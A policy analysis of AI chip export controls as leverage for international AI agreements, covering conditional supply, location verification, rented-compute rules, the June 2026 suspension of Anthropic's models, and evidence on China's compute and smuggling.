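Conditional supply gives a state chips in return for restraint that the supplier can verify, while denial withholds them whatever the state does. Only conditional supply rewards compliance, because a state under denial has no chips to gain by keeping an AI agreement or to lose by breaking it.

The drawback of conditional supply is that the chips also help the buyer prepare a breakout. Let *V* be what the chips are worth to the buyer, and suppose that having them raises the chance that a breakout succeeds from *q*₀ to *q*₁. With *p* and *G* as before, conditional supply deters better than denial if

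*p* × *V* > (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *G*

Suppose a government values a lasting lead at 200 and the chips raise its chance of winning that lead from 20% to 40%. Supplying them adds 40 to its expected gain from cheating. If the suppliers would catch and cut off a violator 80% of the time, the chips have to be worth more than 50 to the government for the threat of losing them to offset that gain. If they would do so only 30% of the time, the chips have to be worth more than 133. If the government values the lead at 1,000, the chips have to be worth more than 250 even at the 80% rate.

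Conditional supply therefore works best on states that want chips for their economies and don't expect to win a race. Denial makes more sense against a determined major power, unless the supplier can disable the chips after delivery. A middle course is to sell enough chips for commercial use but too few for a frontier training run, which would give the buyer much of *V* while raising *q* only a little.

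The United States has mostly denied China AI chips. In August 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip in return for 15% of the revenue, a condition unrelated to how China used AI. A year later, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

An offer of chips for restraint also has to be believable. The AI Overwatch Act, another of the pending bills, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. The Standard reported that this could make it harder for future administrations to loosen them. That would make a threat to withhold chips more credible, since a president could not easily give up the controls in a deal. It would also weaken any promise to release chips, because Congress could block the delivery even after China had kept its side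 of the bargain.

### How slowly a cut-off works

Even a complete cut-off leaves the target with the chips it already has. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a chip stock of 100 units that would double every year, counting both more and better chips, and that it makes 20% of its new chips at home. Under a cut-off, it would add 20 units instead of 100 in the first year, and 40 instead of 200 in the second.

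| Years after the cut-off | Stock without a cut-off | Stock with a cut-off | Share left | Share left if 10% of old chips wear out each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 40% | 35% |
| 3 | 800 | 240 | 30% | 26% |

The share after *n* years is 20% + 80%/2ⁿ. It falls to half in about 17 months and never drops below the 20% that the country makes for itself. Meanwhile the country's compute keeps growing. The last column assumes that the country would have replaced its worn-out chips if it could still import, so wear makes a cut-off work somewhat faster.

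The effect on research is smaller. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so a country left with 40% of its compute would still work at 63% of the pace. Belfield argues that suppliers have strong leverage because each generation of chips is out of date within years or even months, which makes stockpiling hard. The example supports him over several years, but a prepared violator could finish a breakout within the response window.

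Better algorithms let a country do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, then after two years the country's 160 units can do what 1,440 would have done at the start. Its rivals benefit from the same algorithms, so it still has only 40% of the relative strength it would have had without the cut-off. A cut-off can therefore help preserve a rival's lead, but it can't keep a country below a fixed level of dangerous capability for long.

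### Licences, quotas and tranches

The instruments for controlling access are at very different stages. This was their status in early December 2026:

| Instrument | Status | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | In force | New chips |
| Quotas for each country | US rule of January 2025, never enforced and now withdrawn | Future growth |
| Tranches tied to verified AI restraint | Proposal | The next delivery |
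| Location verification | Voluntary or required by Nvidia; US bill pending | Nothing directly |
| Time-limited licences on the chip | Proposal, needs research | Chips it already has |
| Control of rented compute | In force in the United States since 19 November 2026 | Rented capacity, at once |
| Control of access to models | Used by the United States in June 2026 | Hosted models, at once |

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. It suits conditional supply because officials can attach terms, refuse the next application or change the policy towards a whole country. In US practice, the terms mostly concern who will own the chips and whether they might end up with someone else. They don't require the buyer's government to limit its own AI development.

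The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States came to a conditional quota. It exempted 18 close partners and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. It is therefore unknown how many governments would have changed their policies to get a larger allowance.

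Supplying chips in batches would limit what either side could lose at once. Under the assumptions above, a country that missed one quarter's deliveries would have 87% of the compute it expected. That is a mild penalty, but the supplier would have delivered only one quarter's chips before discovering the cheating.

The United States tried something similar with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme under international inspection in return for yearly deliveries of fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of a secret uranium programme and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor within weeks. The conditional supply held back the plutonium programme, which inspectors could watch, but it did not stop the country from trying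 another route to a bomb. Ending the supply then removed its reason to keep the freeze.

### Verifying where chips are

A seller can't enforce conditions on chips that it cannot find. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have some way to check whether advanced chips have reached a forbidden destination, and to report suspected cases. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and Match acts into its version of the annual defence bill. All three were still pending on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

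The bill allows inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. The last option relies on no signal travelling faster than light. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and receives a signed reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 750 km away, because light covers 1,500 km in that time. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but making it seem closer requires extracting its secret key and answering from a machine nearer the server.

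Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the software version of this method as feasible in the near term, citing an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. A version built into the hardware to resist tampering would need more research.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, disputed this in March 2026, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, but his account fits Ansari's assessment.

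The law's strictness would depend on the method the Commerce Department chose. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive, so she wants random or short-notice visits. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose its first requirements, using methods that are feasible on the day the law passes. That wording seems to rule out hardware still in development, at least for the first round.

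On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical checks. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* ("To fight smuggling, Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls") reported that the tool is software running on the customer's servers, with no satellite positioning on the chip and no remote off-switch. A customer determined to divert chips could presumably take them offline first, although that would look suspicious.

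Tracking new chips also leaves the existing ones to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It matched only 15% to particular facilities, though it looked only for large ones. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If every new chip enters a monitored site, the search for existing chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as smaller clusters become dangerous.

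Even if a supplier could track every chip perfectly, it would learn little about a country's restraint, because a chip can be at its licensed location and still be used to train a forbidden model. To make supply conditional on how a country uses its chips, the supplier also needs inspections of the data centres or usage data from the chips.

### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

Time-limited licences would make a cut-off take effect faster. In the most detailed design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits sit across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs. Each circuit holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works. A regulator tops it up by sending a cryptographically signed licence, and if no licence arrives, the logic stops working. Ten thousand such circuits of about 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors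 on an H100. In another design, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

In the stock-and-flow example, suppose the supplier keeps selling for two years but puts licences on every exported chip. The buyer's stock grows to 400, of which 240 are imported chips under licence. If the buyer then violates the agreement and the licences lapse, it is immediately left with 160. A two-year embargo would have left it with the same number, but under licensing the buyer had a reason to comply throughout those two years. The supplier has still taken a risk, because the buyer could use the 240 chips in the meantime and may have trained models that it keeps.

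No such licensing system meets the standard needed for enforcement against a state. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough through the world's stock of chips. If work began now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. He warns that the concentration of chipmaking, which makes this approach possible, may erode over a similar period.

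Securing the chips is harder than designing the circuits, because a government that owns the chips can take them apart in its own laboratories. Ansari argues that designers should aim for seals that show tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use, since they can't make hardware that no state could break. These seals are enough if tampering triggers a response. They don't help much against a state that has decided to break out openly, because it no longer cares about being detected.

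Buyers may also object to these licences, as governments might to Plan A's kill switches. Some designers propose that several governments share the power to renew licences. If all of them had to approve each renewal, any one government could shut down everyone's chips, including those of states that had done nothing wrong. If a majority were enough, the buyer would have to trust that its rivals couldn't form one. Ansari rates such shared control as speculative, and no prototype exists.

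### Rented computing power

Renting out compute is a natural way to make chip access conditional, because it gives the supplier more information and a faster cut-off than selling chips does. The provider can suspend an account in minutes, and the customer keeps none of the chips. The provider also sees the chip-hours, power use and network traffic of each job, and Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work, and a customer can also download its finished model or move to a provider in another country.

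The United States has so far used its control over chips mainly to deny access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said its November rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence if they use controlled chips to give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of processing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each, which is far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

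The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts renting above the limit to a Chinese company, its owner must apply for permission. This gives the United States some control over chips it has already exported without any new hardware, but it relies on owners to know who their customers really are and to report honestly. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

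The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted BIS's earlier advice that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clearer authority, but Congress had not passed the bill when the rule appeared. The announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. Foreign data centre operators will notice the legal doubts and the apparent disagreement when deciding whether to comply.

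### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

The United States has also cut off access to finished models. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, offered its strongest system in two versions. Fable 5 was public and had safeguards that blocked some requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and was available only to a limited group. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, inside or outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

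The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

The government did not explain its concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way round the safeguards. The company said the method it had seen exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from the restricted company, and the government has not published its evidence.

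The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 for some approved organizations on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future ones. Public access returned on 1 July.

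This was a fast and effective way to make a company comply. The loss began within hours, and the company negotiated and got relief after making promises. The effect spread to OpenAI, which limited the first release of its next model at the government's request.

The suspension was a poor way to influence other states. Foreign users lost access because of a dispute between the US government and an American company, so their own governments could not have prevented or ended it. China would have lost little, since American companies already withhold their models from Chinese customers. The most exposed countries were American allies whose businesses had built the models into their work, and an unexplained suspension gives them a reason to keep a second supplier. A state planning an agreement around access to models would need to publish in advance what leads to suspension and what ends it. Anthropic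 asked for much the same thing for itself, a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal is the clearest attempt to turn today's export controls into a conditional supply of chips. He models it on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear states only under international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and monitor compliance. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that came into compliance later could ask the members to reassess.

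He sets out four phases. The first gives each chip a unique identity and records who owns it, and could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second adds audits of the companies that handle the chips. The third requires security features on the chip, such as location verification and remote enforcement. Members make supply depend on participation in the agency only in the fourth phase. The first three phases reward no one, so if the process stalled there, China would face better-enforced restrictions and have nothing to gain by restraint. Nvidia's tracking requirement and the Chip Security Act both belong to those early phases, and the agency does not exist.

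Belfield thinks the producer states would take part because they fear unsafe AI and wouldn't want a "compute haven" to undercut the rules they impose on their own companies. The Montreal Protocol followed similar logic, but its trade ban protected the members' chemical companies from outside competition, while a chip ban reduces sales for the members' chip companies. Nvidia said in July that the proposal to regulate remote access could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. Producer governments would have to resist pressure from these companies for as long as the agreement lasted.

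Conditions on chip access could fail the way conditions on nuclear fuel did with India. The United States supplied fuel for India's Tarapur power station, then stopped because India would not accept inspections of all its nuclear sites. France undermined that condition by taking over the supply in the early 1980s. In 2008 the nuclear exporters, at Washington's urging, exempted India from the inspection requirement altogether because they wanted it as a partner, although it had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No alternative supplier of the most advanced AI chips exists yet, but Chinese manufacturers want to become one.

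Belfield considers three objections to his plan. The first is that it would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and domestic chipmaking, but he replies that the current controls already do. The second is that it would divide states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty. He expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent this. The third is that it could antagonize China. He replies that the current controls cut off all access to advanced chips, while his agreement would at least offer a way to regain it.

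That path would be difficult in practice. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. China would then have to accept inspections by a body it had no part in designing, even though it wants AI governance to run through the United Nations. It would also have to want the chips enough to accept those inspections, but in 2025 Beijing was already telling its companies to avoid some of Nvidia's.

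## What chip controls on China have achieved since 2022

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Nobody else has used chip access against a major power on this scale, so the controls give the best available evidence of how such a power responds. The controls have never been part of an agreement on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones that matter for military advantage.

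### The rules and the ways around them

In 2019 the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and it later stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Wider controls followed in stages.

| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence rules that in effect barred sales of the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make them | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
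| October 2023 | Wider definition that caught the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies had already stockpiled it |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with caps for most countries | Trump's administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Washington relented in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports |
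| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China was near zero in August |
| November 2026 | Licences for renting compute abroad to Chinese companies | China said the rule broke understandings between the two governments |

The 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links, which produced chips such as the H800. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors in January 2025, said it had trained on H800s. The 2023 rules covered powerful chips regardless of link speed, so Nvidia designed the H20. It has about 15% of an H100's processing power but faster memory, so it runs finished models well but trains new ones slowly. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted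 them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Chinese companies also stockpiled between rounds of controls. They had collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). They stockpiled chipmaking tools too. An April 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The rules covered only particular Chinese factories, so others could still buy the machines.

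The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, and is almost seven times as powerful as the H20. Under the January 2026 rule, Washington reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule also capped the volume and required customer screening, controls on remote access and independent testing in the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the government also put a 25% tariff on the chips.

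The latest controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can rent remotely. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. It also warns that third countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

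### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records and production data, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China held roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

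Chinese companies can use more compute than their country holds, because they rent some abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares two totals that include it. Adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Estimating how much compute China's AI companies need for their workloads gives about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished, though the second concedes that they may both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Combining the supply-side total with Epoch's figures gives a rough breakdown:

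| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | about 0.7 million (plausibly 0.3 to 1.6 million) |
| Rented abroad | about 0.8 million (the remainder) |

The last row is the weakest, because it takes one organization's estimate from another's and inherits the errors of both.

The breakdown suggests that if the United States stopped all smuggling and renting, and China found no substitute, Chinese companies would keep about 44% of the compute they now use. On Gan's assumption about how compute affects the pace of research, they would work at two-thirds of their present speed, or at 84% if only the renting stopped. The estimate for stopping both overstates the effect, because better enforcement would not recover chips already smuggled into China.

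It is harder to estimate how much compute China would have had without controls. In late 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other affected countries had been bringing in 20–25% of its data-centre revenue, about twice China's present share of new compute. But American spending on data centres has since grown greatly, which would have reduced China's share even without controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Some of the gap in compute therefore exists because Chinese companies have less money to spend.

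Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls restrict China's access to chips. Epoch found that smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that much if they could get what they needed legally, or if domestic chips worked as well.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It first added up every publicly alleged diversion in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the guess that about a quarter of cases come to light. That gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, and gave 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range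 from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates are close, but each has such a wide range that their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Two cases supply almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed much of it on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and no court has ruled on where the rest went. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

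Trade data and online listings also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The stock stated in the listings implied about 100,000 H100s. Dealers can advertise the chips because selling them is legal inside China.

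Smuggling also depends partly on which chips can be bought legally. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, dealers moved more than $1 billion of banned chips in about three months, and demand for them seemed to fall once Washington eased the restriction. An exporting country can therefore reduce smuggling somewhat by licensing a weaker chip, but that chip also adds to China's compute.

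### Rented compute

The October 2023 rules barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting out computing time counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

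The House committee collected reports on the size of this business. Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Before the deal, Aolani owned about $100 million of hardware. The installation would equal about 80,000 H100s, or about 110 times the limit in the new rule.

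Cloud rental offered the best opportunity since 2022 to make China's access to chips conditional, because the chips were outside China, in countries that depend on American supply. The United States attached no conditions to it for three years, then restricted it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 are commercially available to rent, which suggests that the new rule will be hard to police.

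The Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of renting. If so, companies that built data centres on the opposite understanding, which the bureau's own advice had encouraged, were in breach for three years without knowing it. This interpretation makes the rule stricter but the next one harder to rely on, because a data-centre owner who follows today's guidance cannot be sure it will still apply later.

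### What Huawei and SMIC can produce

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Across Epoch's ranges, the share is at most 6%. Feith, arguing for the controls in a Hudson Institute publication, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output is 1–2% of America's.

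The first cause is that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines. It makes fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older equipment, which adds cost and defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to.

Defects also limit the size of the chips. If they fall at random, the yield, or share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) with no defects, is e^(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14% of 665 mm² dies, the size used in Huawei's best chip of 2025, would have no defects, compared with 30% of 400 mm² dies. Each wafer would therefore produce more than twice as much working silicon with the smaller die. Huawei switched to smaller dies in its 2026 chips,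 and Epoch thinks yield was the likely reason.

Memory is the tighter limit at present. Epoch breaks Huawei's 2026 output down by where the memory comes from:

| Memory source | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

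About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If it also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

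American officials have underestimated Huawei's chip output before. The House committee cites their estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, and Epoch's figure is 800,000. Foreign parts, which an estimate based only on Chinese factories would miss, explain at least some of the difference. TSMC had made nearly 3 million pieces of silicon for a Chinese design company called Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei, and a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found TSMC silicon and South Korean memory.

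Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, and Huawei plans to ship systems this year that join up to 8,192, though messages between distant chips have to share slower connections. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

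These figures change the earlier account of a cut-off, which assumed that a country makes 20% of its new chips at home. If China would otherwise have bought a tenth of Nvidia's output in 2028, production with Chinese memory alone would replace only about a tenth of what it lost. But Epoch also models an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers expand their high-bandwidth output 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, more than half of what Nvidia makes now. The United States would still be far ahead, but China would have enough chips to train very large models no matter what others refused to sell it.

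### The gap between Chinese and American models

In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution put China's best models several months or more behind the American frontier. Scores on at least one broad index have diverged since then, though they don't convert neatly into months. In late September the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new model, slightly ahead of the other leading Chinese open models. Some Chinese companies also have models they don't release openly, so China's best model may score higher.

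Chinese AI models lag by months, while China's chip industry is three to four years behind. Chan attributes the smaller gap in models to more efficient methods, smuggling, overseas compute and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have accused several Chinese laboratories of using networks of disguised accounts to distill their models on a large scale. Chan thinks that distillation helps only up to a point and that the Chinese laboratories' published research shows real innovation.

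The model gap is therefore a poor measure of what the controls do. A follower that learns from the leader can stay a few months behind with far less compute, as the follower in Gan's model does. The compute gap has other effects, such as limiting how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run at once. It would matter more if the leader stopped publishing and sealed off its models, since the follower would then have to rely on its own research.

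### The dispute over whether the controls work

The House committee argues that the controls work wherever governments apply them early and to the whole country. Its best example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China has been unable to buy since 2019. China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The committee blames the weaker results of other controls on gaps in the rules and their enforcement. American officials need China's permission to check where a chipmaking tool has gone, may wait weeks or months for it, and then travel under escort. Chinese factories have also upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. By this reasoning, stricter rules and more inspectors would make the other controls work more like the EUV ban.

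Chatham House, a British think tank, replies that any single point of control will be evaded because demand for AI makes smuggling profitable and algorithms keep improving. Chan accepts that the controls have slowed China in the near term but thinks they may speed up its chip industry later. Domestic makers had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from 90% or more before the controls tightened. SMIC is testing a Chinese-made deep ultraviolet machine, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. Chinese foundries hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

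Some of the growth in China's chip industry is weaker evidence of the controls' effect than it looks. Part of Huawei's 2025 output was foreign silicon and memory in a Chinese package. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 also moved buyers to domestic chips that they might not have chosen. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and in 2014 its government set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. The controls can only have changed how fast China moved and how much it was willing to spend, and nobody can observe what it would have done without them.

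The two sides disagree more about which years matter than about the facts. Epoch's estimates support the committee's view until about 2028, when Chinese memory is scarce and stockpiles are gone, but fit Chan's view better from 2030 on. An agreement that relied on denying China chips would work best if the dangerous years came soon. By the time Plan A's pause began, China might have its own supply.

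### The missing H200 orders

Chinese companies' response to the H200 licences is a test of whether the controls hold Chinese AI back. If they do, the companies should have bought every H200 that Washington would license, whereas they should have shown little interest if Chinese chips have made American ones unnecessary.

The early reports fitted the first prediction. According to the House committee, after the January rule Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could total more than 400,000 chips, and Chinese cloud providers reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more. Those 400,000 chips alone would have increased China's compute by about a fifth. But The Standard reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue from China was still near zero in August. Companies usually book a sale on delivery, so some orders may not have been delivered yet, but seven months is a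 long wait for buyers who are short of compute.

One explanation is that the Chinese government held its companies back to protect demand for Huawei and other domestic makers. China's response to the H20 supports this. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports, and sales did not resume. The reported H200 orders also needed Beijing's approval. Wei Shaojun, a vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has said that China imports chips in order to catch up and eventually take the lead. A government with that aim would let in only enough chips to keep its best laboratories competitive.

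The American terms may also have put buyers off. They would have had to cover a 25% tariff, wait for the chips to be tested in the United States, and accept limits on who could use them. This would explain slow sales, though not the slow sales of the H20, which had lighter terms.

Chinese companies could also get better chips elsewhere. A B200 has more than twice the processing power of an H200. The Financial Times found in 2025 that the B200 was both the most sought-after and the most widely available chip on China's black market, and ByteDance could rent thousands in Malaysia. The November rule will help show how much access to these better chips mattered. If Chinese companies were neglecting the H200 because they had rented B200s, their demand for H200 licences should jump after February 2027.

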